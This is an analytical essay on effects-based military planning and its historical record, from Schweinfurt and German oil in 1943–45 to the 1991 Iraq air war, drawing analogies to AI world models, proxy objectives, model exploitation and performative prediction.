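# Effects-based operations and the risks of optimising against a simplified model of the world

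## How effects-based operations were meant to work

Effects-based operations (EBO) is a method of military planning that US Air Force officers developed around the time of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. In the early 2000s, US Joint Forces Command, then responsible for developing and testing ways for the services to fight together, extended it from bombing to whole campaigns. Planners start with a change they want in an enemy's condition or behaviour and work back to the actions they predict will cause it. To do this, they need a description of the enemy as a system of connected parts that is good enough to predict how an attack on one part will affect the others. Joint Forces Command dropped the doctrine in 2008, when its commander judged that war was less predictable than the doctrine assumed, but the Air Force kept it.

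Effects-based operations follow a general method that designers of AI agents also use. The method is to build a simplified model of part of the world, search it for the action with the best predicted result, and then take that action in the real world. The search can consider only what is in the model. How much harm this does depends on what the model leaves out and whether an opponent has a reason to find it.

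### The enemy as five rings

The Air Force planners began with a very simple model. John Warden, a colonel who helped to plan the 1991 campaign, set it out in a chapter of *Battlefield of the Future*. Warden held that every organisation has the same five parts, whether it is a state, a drug cartel or a power company, and drew them as concentric rings. Leadership sits in the middle. Around it come the organic essentials (the energy, food and money without which the organisation stops), then infrastructure, then population, and on the outside the fielded forces that protect the rest. These are some of Warden's own entries:

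| Ring | State | Electric company | Human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Government, its communications and security | Central control | Brain, eyes, nerves |
| Organic essentials | Energy, food, money | Heat or water power in, electricity out | Food and oxygen |
| Infrastructure | Roads, airfields, factories | Transmission lines | Vessels, bones, muscles |
| Population | People | Workers | Cells |
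| Fielded forces | Military, police, firemen | Repairmen | White blood cells |

Warden argued that every attack should aim to influence the enemy leader, directly or indirectly, because only the leader can agree to the attacker's terms. The army is a shield, and fighting it is "at best a means to an end". Attackers should work from the central ring outwards. They can increase the harm that resisting brings until the leader gives way, or damage so much of the system that it can no longer act, which Warden called paralysis. Where planners need more detail, they divide one part of the system into five rings of its own, and repeat this until they know enough to act. A country's electricity supply, for example, has its own control room, fuel, lines, workers and repair crews.

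Warden saw it as a great advantage that planners using the rings could do without most of the endless information they could collect about a country. This helps only if the rings separate the facts that matter from the ones that don't, which other officers doubted. Richard Szafranski, another colonel, argued in the same volume that the scheme suits smaller industrialised states and is of doubtful use against terrorists or insurgents. Pietrucha (2015), in *The Five-Ring Circus*, objected that even single-party dictatorships spread control too widely for a strike at the centre to paralyse them.

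In *Interview with John Warden*, Warden told Gautam that the rings were first a way to explain what air power does for a nation and only later became a targeting tool. A much simplified model can still work as an explanation, but a planner who uses it to choose targets needs the particular connections to be where the model shows them.

### From effect to target

David Deptula, who wrote the daily attack plans in 1991, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *The Assault on EBO* that the initial plan had a column labelled "effects". His *Effects-Based Operations* (2001) contrasts this approach with ordinary targeting, in which officers normally took a list of sites and worked out how many bombs would do a specified level of damage to each. Deptula instead asked what a site did for the enemy, and how little force would stop it from doing that.

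Deptula gave the example of an air-defence system that draws its power from the local grid. Shutting down the grid takes much less force than destroying every element of the air defences, and the result is the same for an attacker who only wants to fly past them. One of the 1991 planners made a similar point about command bunkers, saying that if a 2,000-pound bomb hit the far end of the planners' own building, they might survive but would leave.

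Deptula therefore judged success by whether the system still worked in the area that mattered, whereas a staff planning for destruction would count damaged sites. If the system had stopped working there, an undamaged power station was no reason to send more aircraft.

Planners could send the aircraft this saved to other targets and so attack many systems at once. Deptula called this parallel war, after parallel electrical circuits. One purpose of it was to hit systems faster than the enemy could repair them, adapt or find alternatives, so the theory took account of enemy adaptation from early on. Deptula also granted that no intelligence service will ever fully comprehend an enemy's systems and that an enemy may react in ways nobody anticipated. The criticism that EBO assumes a passive, perfectly known enemy therefore does not apply to this version. Still, Deptula mostly assumed that surprises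 would require more force and a longer war, and he gave little attention to the possibility that the enemy's reaction could make the desired effect impossible to achieve.

### What Joint Forces Command added

Most of Deptula's worked examples involve machinery. Joint Forces Command wanted to plan the same way against governments, economies and societies, which required a much larger model of the adversary.

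It drew the map using system-of-systems analysis (SoSA), which describes an adversary as nodes and links across six kinds of system: political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure. In U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004), a node is a person, place or physical thing, and a link can be physical, functional or behavioural. For example, a power cable, a supply contract and a minister's habit of deferring to a brother could all be links on the same map.

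Operational net assessment (ONA) was both the process that turned the chart into options and the database that stored them. A standing headquarters on each regional commander's staff was to build the database before any crisis. The commander would name a country or region to study, and analysts would map its nodes and links. A mixed team would then list effects the United States might want, attach nodes to each effect, and attach actions to each node. The actions could be diplomatic, informational, military or economic. The team would note each action's secondary and unintended effects and assign the resources to carry it out. When a crisis came, planners would update the database and build their courses of action from the chains of effects, nodes and actions that the team had already analysed.

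In AFCEA's 2001 article *Operation(al) Transformation*, David Ozolek of the command's experimentation directorate said that commanders using EBO would need "an absolutely detailed understanding of the enemy". With that understanding, he said, EBO might reduce the ordnance transported for each target destroyed from 180,000 pounds, his figure for the Gulf War, to 250 pounds.

Gregor, in *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations*, defended effects-based operations against most of their critics but conceded that early examples of system-of-systems analysis (SoSA) were merely collections of facts, because nobody had first defined the problem the facts were supposed to bear on.

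### One plan from start to finish

Suppose a state called Red defends its northern province with twelve missile batteries. Four radar posts report to one operations centre, which tells the batteries where to aim. A single substation powers the centre and the radars. A friendly commander wants to fly relief supplies across the province for ten days.

The planners' first job is to restate that objective as a desired effect. U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted effects to describe what the adversary does or does not do. In its example, the objective of keeping the imaginary Straits of Hondo open became "Red does not prevent shipping and friendly access". Planners then split that into narrower effects, such as Red not mining the straits. For the objective above, the desired effect would be that Red does not fire on aircraft over the north, and a narrower effect would be that the operations centre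 does not pass targets to the batteries.

The planners then choose a node to act on. The nodes on the map include the batteries, the radar posts, the centre, the substation and the defence minister, each with a set of possible actions. The minister might respond to a threat of sanctions. Destroying all twelve batteries might take forty aircraft, while two could wreck the substation's transformers, so the planners choose the substation.

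They then write down what they expect to follow. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Joint Forces Command Glossary* separates direct effects, which are first-order and follow from the action with nothing in between, from indirect effects, which are second- or third-order and work through some intermediate step. Indirect effects tend to arrive late and can be difficult to recognise. In the invented case:

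- First-order: the substation stops supplying current.
- Second-order: the operations centre and the radars go dark.
- Third-order: the batteries have no targets to aim at and stop firing.

In *Thinking Effects*, Mann, Endersby and Searle (2002) regarded the causal linkages between such steps as perhaps the most critical element of the method, because they explain why planners believe an action will produce the effect. Planners can easily be too confident about a chain of these linkages. If a strike has an 80% chance of cutting the current, and each later effect has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the third-order effect happens only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). U.S. Joint Forces Command's list of the ONA database's contents includes a rationale for the entries but no probabilities.

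The strike will also have unwanted effects. The same substation may supply a hospital, for example. Colonel Allan Bacon of the Marine Corps gave AFCEA a similar example, in which troops cut a town's power because the residents have not handed over their illegal weapons. A visiting journalist's child, who is on a respirator, dies, and the world learns that the military caused the death. The effects have then spread from the electrical system, where an engineer can trace them, to politics, where tracing them is largely guesswork.

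After the strike, the planners use two kinds of measure. Measures of performance show whether the aircraft did what they were sent to do, such as whether the bombs hit the transformers and how badly they damaged them. Measures of effectiveness show whether the desired effect has come about. U.S. Joint Forces Command described measures of performance as objective and measures of effectiveness as "most often subjective indicators". The planners cannot directly observe whether the batteries can still aim, so they might count radar emissions. That count is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the intended one. It can mislead them because a radar with no power and a radar whose crew has switched it off to hide it look the same from the air.

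If the transformers have been destroyed but the batteries are still firing, the planners revise the map, choose another node and repeat the process. Defenders of EBO emphasised this loop. Gregor argued that inferences about social causes are never certain, and that ONA and the measures were meant to give planners more data to reason from. An Air Force document quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine similarly said that planners cannot reliably predict the long-term consequences of some actions, so planning and execution "must be flexible and adaptive".

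On paper, EBO was a cycle of prediction and correction that did not require a perfect forecast. But planners could correct only as fast as assessments came in, and U.S. Joint Forces Command itself called assessment possibly the most challenging component. Correction also could not undo irreversible effects of the first strike, such as the death in Bacon's example.

### The chain as model-based planning

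Neither Deptula nor Joint Forces Command wrote in the vocabulary of AI planning. The correspondence is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

A *world model* is a representation that predicts what follows from an action. In reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns from rewards, it estimates how likely an action in a given situation is to lead to each possible next situation. The map of nodes and links, with its predicted effects, is a world model written mostly in words.

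The *objective* is whatever the planner tries to achieve or maximise. To search the model, the planner has to state the objective in variables that the model contains. "No battery fires" already meets this requirement, but "the province is safe for relief flights" doesn't meet it until somebody decides which states of which nodes count as safe.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing which action to take in each situation. It can be as short as a single strike, or longer, such as "Strike the substation, and if the lights come back within a day, strike the repair depot."

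The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead a planner considers the consequences of an action when choosing it. If the hospital has fuel for two days, a planner who looks one night ahead will miss the harm to patients that a planner who looks ten days ahead would see.

The planner then searches for the best policy by running each candidate through the world model, adding up how well the predicted results serve the objective over the horizon, and keeping the one with the highest total. A staff with a database might compare a few dozen policies this way, but a computer can compare millions, which matters for one of the errors below.

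### How the prediction can fail

The model can be wrong about the current situation. In the invented case, the operations centre might have a diesel generator that no analyst recorded. Better intelligence can fill such gaps, but it helps much less with model misspecification, where the model's variables or structure cannot represent the real process, whatever values the analysts enter.

Searching for the best plan adds its own error. Even if the planners' estimates are right on average, the top-ranked action will tend to be one they overestimated, because overestimating an action raises its rank. If ten actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the top estimate is on average about one and a half standard deviations too high. With a hundred actions, it is about two and a half. A longer list may also turn up an action that really is better, but the top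 score becomes less trustworthy as the list grows. The substation might lead a list of fifty nodes because the analysts missed its backup supply. When optimisation favours a policy because of errors in the world model, so that the policy scores well in the model and worse in reality, this is called *model exploitation*, and it can happen without an opponent.

An *adaptive response* needs an opponent, or at least people who notice what is happening to them. The map may have been accurate on the night of the strike, and the substation may have been the best target on it, but Red's battery commanders then post spotters with field telephones and keep firing. Intelligence gathered beforehand could not have recorded this arrangement, because Red made it only in response to the strike.

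Planners can try to anticipate such moves by having someone play the adversary. U.S. Joint Forces Command called the adversary a complex, adaptive system and wanted a "red team" to study how the United States looked from the other side. But its database was to hold effects, nodes, actions, resources, consequences, links and rationales, with no separate entry for the adversary's reaction to the plan. Planners would presumably have had to record that reaction under consequences, one action at a time.

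After any of these failures, the planners would see much the same evidence, with the transformers wrecked and missiles still being fired. If the cause is a generator they missed, bombing it may well stop the attacks, but it would achieve nothing if commanders have stopped relying on the operations centre.

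## German ball bearings, 1943 to 1945: how a targeted economy adapts

Half a century before Warden drew the five rings, instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School taught that a modern economy is so tightly connected that bombers could bring most of it to a stop by destroying a few well-chosen industries. This became known as the industrial web theory, and West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, judged it more similar to Warden's theory than different. American bombers tried it on Germany from 1943, and the results are unusually well documented. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), with a planned staff of more than a thousand, then went through factory records and questioned German officials.

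### Why bearings

Nobody at the school set the theory out in a single document, so West pieced it together from lecture notes and course texts. Muir Fairchild, who taught bombardment there, told students in 1939 that an economy depends on the "continued functioning of each one of its individual elements". A country's capacity to fight depended on its economy, and the instructors thought its people's morale did too, so the same bombs could attack both. Fairchild added that choosing the targets was a job more for economists and statisticians than for soldiers.

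The Army Air Forces acted on this in December 1942, when their commander, Henry Arnold, ordered the study that produced the Committee of Operations Analysts. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the committee's members included financiers, a historian, officers and people from the wartime intelligence agencies, but no specialist in industrial engineering. By March 1943 they had studied nineteen German industries.

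The analysts took substitution into account. For each industry they asked what the front line needed at a minimum, what stocks and alternatives Germany had, and how long the loss of a plant would take to weaken the army. Air intelligence officers had already seen how easily spare capacity could be overlooked. When they asked American railway experts how much capacity the United States could lose, the experts replied that the railways were already strained and any cut would be serious. After further study, the officers estimated that the country could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without harming the war effort.

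The committee asked the right question about ball bearings but reached the wrong answer. A ball bearing lets a shaft turn with very little friction, and the German war industry used enormous numbers of them. A typical aircraft engine had more than 1,000 and an 88 mm anti-aircraft gun had 47, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt*. Plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, or nearly two-thirds according to the same magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). The committee reasoned that destroying these plants would cause a shortage that spread to all high-speed equipment, and it expected the effect to begin within a month. British and American experts believed that stockpiling bearings was impracticable and that Germany had not done it. The committee ranked bearings second, behind aircraft and ahead of oil, and the final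 bombing plan listed enough plants to remove 76% of production.

Much of this was true. The Survey agreed that Germany could not fight without an adequate supply of bearings and that the industry was heavily concentrated. The weak step in the reasoning was the later assumption that making fewer bearings would mean making fewer weapons.

### The raids

American commanders attacked Schweinfurt before they had fighters with the range to escort the bombers there. Haywood Hansell, who had helped write the bombing plan, explained in *Execution and Evaluation* that they feared the Germans would notice how exposed the factories were and disperse them.

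On 17 August 1943, 376 B-17 bombers set out for Schweinfurt and for an aircraft factory at Regensburg. The Germans shot down 60 of them, or 16%. The Survey attributes 36 of those losses to the Schweinfurt force, while the official history attributes 24. The bombing worked, at least at first, as the output of balls at the Kugelfischer works fell from 140 tons in July to 50 in September.

In the second raid, on 14 October, the Americans lost another 60 bombers out of 291. The Air University History Office's *'Black Thursday'* puts the number of men killed or captured at 600. The crews put 88 bombs directly on factory buildings. Allied analysts estimated that Germany had lost over half its capacity to make bearings, and Arnold told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." In fact the raid had damaged only about 10% of the machines. The fallen roofs and walls showed up well in photographs, but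 most of the machine tools underneath had survived.

The bombers did not return for four months, partly because their commanders thought no more raids were needed and partly because they could not keep losing a fifth of the force on each raid. Other raids followed in 1944, but by that autumn bearing production was back at its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the whole campaign had "any measurable effect on essential war production". Aircraft factories were among the heaviest users of bearings, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942.

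### What replaced the missing bearings

Germany turned out to have substantial stocks of bearings. An official with unlimited priority to requisition men and materials repaired the plants and began to disperse them. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearing, and buyers looked for more in Sweden and Switzerland. All of this was easier because the economy had so much slack. The Survey found that much of German industry had worked a single shift throughout the war, with plant and machinery to spare.

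The economist Mancur Olson re-examined the case in 1962. According to a VoxEU column on his work, a high proportion of Germany's ball bearings had been going into equipment that would have worked just as well with plain bearings, which have no balls or rollers. Manufacturers could therefore keep the remaining ball bearings for the few uses that needed them.

Olson blamed the error on models with fixed coefficients. The best-known is the input-output table of the economist Wassily Leontief, which records how much of each input an industry uses to make one unit of its product. If engine factories use 1,000 bearings per engine and the coefficient cannot change, halving the supply of bearings halves the output of engines. The coefficient may be an accurate record of what factories did while bearings were plentiful, but it can't be used to predict what their designers would do in a shortage. Harrison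 and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, describe this framework as dominant in choosing targets for precision bombing, and note that Leontief worked for the US Office of Strategic Services during the war.

Adapting to the bombing used up resources and reduced what Germany could produce, so "no measurable effect" does not mean that the bombing did no harm. Harrison and Voth report that 4,100 factories moved in the year to November 1944 and took more than 70% of the available construction materials. German sources estimated that dispersal alone reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. The scattered plants also depended more on the railways, which became a serious weakness once the Allies bombed those too. Rising production totals hide some of these losses. After the war, British investigators worked out what German arms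 plants could have made, and actual production began to fall short of that figure in the second quarter of 1943.

Meanwhile, the Allies tried to cut off Germany's supply of substitutes. In May 1944 *Swedish Ball-Bearings*, a newspaper report from New York, described an American envoy with authority to spend 30 million dollars on the entire output of the Swedish firm SKF, so that none would reach Germany. SKF also had a plant in Schweinfurt, as Time pointed out during the war, so the Americans were bombing one branch of the company while trying to buy the output of another.

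### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the mechanism Olson described. A country makes 100 units of bearings a month, and its arms factories need all 100 to produce an arms output of 100. If a raid halves the supply, a planner with a fixed-coefficient model predicts that arms output will fall to 50.

The country then imports 10 units a month and takes 20 from its stocks, which gives it 80. Its engineers also redesign equipment so that 80 units are enough to keep output at 100.

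Now suppose the stocks held 60 units at the start, so they last three months. If repairs bring home production up to 70 by the fourth month, then 70 plus 10 of imports covers the need and the country never feels the raid at the front. But if the bombers return before the repairs make any difference and halve home production again, to 25, the stocks are gone and only the imports and the redesign still help:

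| | Static model | After one raid | Month 4, after a second raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home production | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Imports | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| From stocks | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Bearings available | 50 | 80 | 35 |
| Bearings needed for full output | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Arms output | 50 | 100 | 44 |

The second raid does a great deal of damage, but output stays above the 25 that the static model would predict for two raids. If the attacker also buys up the imports, output drops to 31. The example favours the defender by assuming that the redesign happens at once. In practice, engineers need months, and stocks matter mainly because they provide that time. An attacker who can strike faster than the defender recovers can therefore do much more damage than one who strikes once and waits.

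Hansell, who defended the Schweinfurt raids, thought the objective "obviously well chosen". He quoted Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, who said after the war that continuous attacks would have critically weakened arms production in two months and stopped it in four. The Survey also thought the situation might have become critical if more raids had followed the first two. According to Hansell, the supply of bearings was nearly exhausted when the factories began to recover, and some manufacturers were sending motorcyclists to Schweinfurt to fetch bearings by the case.

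There are reasons to discount some of this. Hansell had helped to plan the offensive, and Harrison and Voth warn that it is hard to identify any German source with a clear reason to tell the truth. The official history says that a lack of bearings never seriously hampered the Germans. Still, it seems likely that a sustained campaign would have hurt. It is less clear that the Americans could have flown one in 1943, because at October's loss rate they would have lost about half their bombers in three more raids without replacements. The planners could not choose a sustained campaign until they had long-range escorts, and by then the industry had reorganised. Commanders had hurried to attack before the Germans dispersed the plants, but the attack gave the Germans their reason to disperse them. The official history concludes that the attacks of 1943 left German industry better placed to withstand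 later bombing.

### When the response depends on the action

In general, a planner gains J(a, r) from action a when the other side behaves in way r. Intelligence officers can study how the other side behaves before the attack, r₀, and the planner chooses the a that gives the largest J(a, r₀). But the attack changes the other side's behaviour to r*(a), its response to that action, so the planner actually gets J(a, r*(a)). If J is the arms output lost in the first month of the example, the planner expects 50 and gets 0.

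Overestimating the gain can lead to a bad choice when some losses are much easier to replace than others. If adaptation took 20 points off every option, the best target would stay the same. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that raids on fuel plants are expected to cause a loss of 40 and the enemy can recover only 5 of it. A planner who holds r₀ fixed chooses bearings, because their expected loss is 50, and achieves 0 instead of the 35 that fuel would have given. Better statistics on how many bearings go into an engine would not change that choice, because they are statistics about r₀.

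Economists met the same difficulty in peacetime. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to governments forecasting the effects of a new policy with equations fitted to past data, an objection now known as the Lucas critique. The coefficients in those equations summarise decisions that people made under the old policy, and a new policy gives them reason to decide differently. In the standard example, past data may show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If a government then raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas proposed modelling what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and working out their behaviour from that. Applied to bearings, this would mean asking what an engine designer could do without them,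 regardless of what designers had done so far. This application is an inference, although Olson's complaint about fixed coefficients is very close to it.

Machine learning has a more recent version. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt studied predictive models that change the data they are meant to predict. If a bank scores loan applicants by some feature of their finances, for instance, applicants will start to change that feature. They defined the *performative risk* of a model as

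PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss from a wrong prediction on a case z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases once people respond to the model. Ordinary training treats this distribution as fixed, as the bombing planner treats r₀. In the formula, θ affects both the prediction and the distribution of cases, just as a appears twice in J(a, r*(a)).

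An obvious remedy is to deploy the model, collect new data, retrain and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and people respond mildly enough to changes in the model. If they respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. Even when it does, the model only suits the data it has itself produced, and another might do better once people had responded to it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the stable model can be far from the best one, and gave conditions under which it is possible to search for the best one directly. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2022), let the response depend on the current state of the population as well as on the model. This is closer to what happened at Schweinfurt,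 where the October raid hit an industry that had been adapting since August.

A military staff that strikes, assesses the damage and plans again is doing something like retraining. This comparison is an inference, and it has two obvious limits. First, the attackers lost 60 bombers in the October raid on Schweinfurt alone, so the staff could not repeat the cycle many times. Second, the people in these models respond for reasons of their own, while Speer's ministry chose its response to defeat the attack. Against a hostile and competent opponent, r*(a) is whichever feasible response makes J smallest, so the planner wants a target for which even the enemy's best response is poor.

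### Oil in 1944

Oil was such a target. The main campaign against it began in May 1944, and the industrial web theory largely held. Monthly output from Germany's synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, fell from an average of 316,000 tons when the attacks started to 17,000 by September. Their output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

The Germans responded to the attacks on their oil plants as energetically as they had over bearings. The Survey records that Edmund Geilenberg, who was in charge of repairs, had as many as 350,000 men rebuilding and dispersing the plants and digging underground sites. But synthetic oil plants are large, complex and hard to break up and move, and the dispersal was still incomplete when the war ended. Thirteen plants made almost all of the aviation petrol. Stocks had been tight from the beginning and were practically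 gone within six months. Olson pointed out that the synthetic plants were themselves a substitute, built because Germany had so little natural oil, so there was little left to switch to.

The bombers also kept coming back for a year, as they did in the second raid of the invented example. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid on 12 May. The Americans hit it again on 28 May, and within six weeks it had recovered to 75% of capacity. Bombers attacked it four more times in July, and 22 times in all. Leuna averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

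In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks at a bridgehead on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks could not move for lack of petrol.

The oil and bearing campaigns are hard to compare, however, because by 1944 the bombers had escorts and there were far more of them. Leuna alone took 18,328 tons of bombs, about one and a half times as much as the Survey counts for the entire bearing campaign, so nobody can say how bearings would have fared under the same weight of attack. Bombing was also not the only cause of the oil shortage, since the Soviet army took Romania's oilfields in August 1944. Harrison and Voth credit the final collapse of German arms production to attacks on oil and transport together, though the Committee of Operations Analysts had put transport ninth on its list. Their evidence for transport is particularly good. Rail shipments fell in the districts that the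 Allies bombed and held up in the others, and arms production fell a month or two after shipments did.

The committee also made errors in its model of oil. It had ranked oil below bearings because it thought Germany had enough spare refining capacity to delay the effect of bombing. It had also failed to see how closely the oil plants were tied to the rest of the chemical industry. This time the missing connection worked in the planners' favour, because the same plants made most of Germany's nitrogen, which explosives require. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944, and German munitions factories ended up padding their shells with rock salt.

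## Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999: the campaigns claimed as successes

Defenders of effects-based operations usually rest their case on two campaigns fought with far better weapons than the bombers of 1943 had. *Improvisation Won't Do It* (2008), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, summarises their argument that attacks on Iraq's electricity grid in 1991 shut down its air defences, much as in Deptula's example, and that strikes on high-value targets in Serbia in 1999 "forced the Belgrade regime to capitulate".

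The claim about Iraq describes a *physical effect*, in which a strike on one node stops a technical system from working, whereas the claim about Serbia describes a *behavioural effect*, in which a leader does what the attacker wants because the systems around him have stopped working. An engineer with a good wiring diagram can often predict physical effects. Behavioural effects also depend on the leader's beliefs, fears and alternatives, which a wiring diagram does not show.

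### The plan for Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States started bombing on 17 January 1991 and drove the Iraqi army out with a ground offensive in the last four days of a 43-day war. Warden's staff had drafted the first air plan, and a group in Riyadh that included Deptula developed it. The planners wanted to disable air defence, electricity and command in the same few nights, so that each loss would make the others harder to cope with. For example, a power cut would force command bunkers, telephone exchanges and radar centres on to back-up generators, and raids on refineries would limit the generators' fuel.

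Laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft made this feasible. In a comparison from the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), twelve sorties with guided bombs attacked 26 separate targets, while twelve with unguided bombs attacked two. The F-117 stealth aircraft could reach Baghdad on the first night, before the coalition had suppressed the city's defences. The coalition lost 38 combat aircraft to enemy fire in the whole war, whereas the Americans had lost 60 bombers in a single day over Schweinfurt.

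Eliot Cohen, a civilian academic, directed the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which is candid about what went wrong. Its evidence is much better on physical effects than on behavioural ones. The investigators had satellite images and reports from international teams that visited bombed sites, but few high-level Iraqi documents, and they called Iraqi plans and intentions their most crucial blind spot.

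### What the bombing disabled

Electricity was the clearest success. Iraq had about 25 major power plants and more than 140 transformer stations on a national grid. The coalition struck eleven plants in the first two days and eighteen in all, along with nine transformer stations. By 9 February about 88% of generating capacity was out of action. The whole campaign included some 280 strikes on the power system. Intelligence analysts later suggested that hitting three major plants at once would probably have shut down the grid. Iraqi engineers caused some of the outage themselves while trying to protect their equipment. The manager of a large plant at Nasiriyah disconnected it on 19 January, although the bombs had not done enough damage to stop it.

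The coalition also gained control of the air quickly. By the ninth day the Iraqi air force was flying fewer than five sorties a day. The U.S. Air Force survey judged that the attacks had blinded and suppressed the central air-defence system, though guns and heat-seeking missiles remained a threat at low altitude.

It is much harder to support the 2008 editorial's implication that the power cut caused this. In the same weeks as it attacked the grid, the coalition bombed air-defence command centres directly, fired anti-radar missiles at the batteries and shot down 33 Iraqi aeroplanes. Its planners had also assumed that most military systems had back-up generators. And the Iraqi air force had little intention of fighting. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had said during the war with Iran, "We will not use our air force. We will keep it." The survey attributed the fall in Iraqi flying as much to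 this habit of preserving aircraft as to the coalition's skill.

Iraq was also a favourable place to try the method. Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* described Iraq's missile cover as limited and thin, and said its radars mostly could not detect stealth aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Semifinal Verdict*, the Pentagon's official report stressed how well the circumstances suited an air offensive.

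The attacks on Iraq's oil show that a large physical effect can fail to matter. The coalition stopped more than 90% of Iraq's refining with a small number of precise strikes, but destroyed only about a fifth of the fuel in storage. The Iraqi army in Kuwait was in trenches and using very little fuel. It had enough diesel for weeks or months, much longer than the hundred-hour ground war.

Iraq's communications held out much better than the planners expected. Iraq could send messages by buried cable, microwave relay or fibre-optic line, and its computerised exchanges could route calls around damage. F-117s hit Baghdad's most important telephone exchange on the first and fifth days, but by the end of the second week it was clear that the national system had not collapsed. Planners kept looking for the link whose loss would bring it down. Their list of communications targets grew from 56 to nearly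 150, and aircraft brought down two bridges in central Baghdad partly because fibre-optic cables ran across them. On 25 February Saddam could apparently still send his army in Kuwait the order to withdraw. A stationary army needs few messages, so the coalition would have had to cut almost every link to isolate it.

The least successful attacks were on targets that Iraq could move or hide. Iraqi crews fired 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from mobile launchers, and set out decoys that UN inspectors later could not tell from real launchers at more than 25 yards. Patrolling aircraft saw 42 launches, but the aircrews located the launcher well enough to bomb it only eight times. Launches fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to an average of 1.5 afterwards, so the patrols probably disrupted the Iraqi crews, but the U.S. Air Force survey found no indisputable proof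 that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

After Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq spent the next decade dispersing and concealing its nuclear programme and pursuing three separate ways of enriching uranium. During the 1991 war the Iraqis moved material and equipment out of the known sites, so many accurate bombs hit nearly empty buildings. By mid-1992, UN inspectors had found and destroyed more of the programme than the bombing had. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, concluded that the coalition could not fully achieve some objectives because intelligence had failed to identify certain targets. Better intelligence would have helped, but only until the Iraqis moved the material and equipment.

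The survey concluded from these cases that, in general, bombing was less effective the more a target could hide or adapt, and a power station can do neither. This fits the German experience with bearings and oil. The physical prediction is therefore fairly reliable for large, fixed installations that are few in number and hard to replace.

### What Saddam Hussein did next

The planners also hoped to change how Iraqis behaved. A briefing slide from September 1990 listed a change of regime among the expected results. General Buster Glosson, who led the planning group in Riyadh, thought that "putting the lights out in Baghdad" would show people that Saddam could not even keep the electricity on. Planners in Washington argued about how much effect a blackout would have on people, which they could not work out from a map of the grid. Some, especially those who had travelled in the Middle East,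 expected little effect in a country where farmers still ploughed by hand, while others thought that oil money had made city people dependent on electricity.

The bombing caused a blackout but did not bring down Saddam. He kept his army in Kuwait for more than five weeks of bombing and ordered the withdrawal only after the ground offensive had begun. Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south rebelled after the war, and he crushed both rebellions. The U.S. Air Force survey found no hard evidence that the blackout had hampered the leadership or changed popular attitudes. It could not estimate, even roughly, how much nearly 850 strikes on leadership and communications targets had disrupted the government.

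The survey argued that overthrowing Saddam was the wrong standard for judging the strikes. By that standard they would count as a complete failure in one of the most successful campaigns in history, so it seemed more sensible to ask how far they had disrupted his government. This is a fair way to judge the war, which the coalition plainly won, but it leaves out the forecast that a test of EBO needs to examine. About 85% of the coalition's strikes on surface targets fell outside the strategic categories, and most of those hit Iraqi ground forces. Pietrucha pointed out that it still took an army to get the Iraqis out of Kuwait.

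One leadership strike changed the behaviour of the attackers rather than that of the Iraqi government. On 13 February 1991, two F-117s each dropped a bomb into the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed was a command post. Families had been sheltering on its upper level at night, and Iraqi sources reported 200 to 300 civilian deaths, including more than 100 children. After pictures of the aftermath appeared on television, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, began personally reviewing every target in central Baghdad, and strikes on leadership targets fell sharply for a week.

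### The civilians who depended on the grid

President Bush wanted to avoid long-term damage to the Iraqi economy, so Glosson told planners to aim at transformers and switching yards, which are quicker to repair than generators. His memo did not reach all the units involved until early February. By then, many crews had bombed the generator halls, which were larger and which their training had taught them to prefer.

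Water pumps and sewage works ran on the same grid. William Arkin of Greenpeace estimated that the bombing directly killed about 2,300 civilians, which is low for a campaign of this size. But he also estimated that 70,000 to 90,000 more people than normal died between April and December 1991, mainly because Iraq lacked the electricity to purify water and treat sewage. By May, a Harvard team was reporting sharp rises in cholera, typhoid and gastroenteritis among children.

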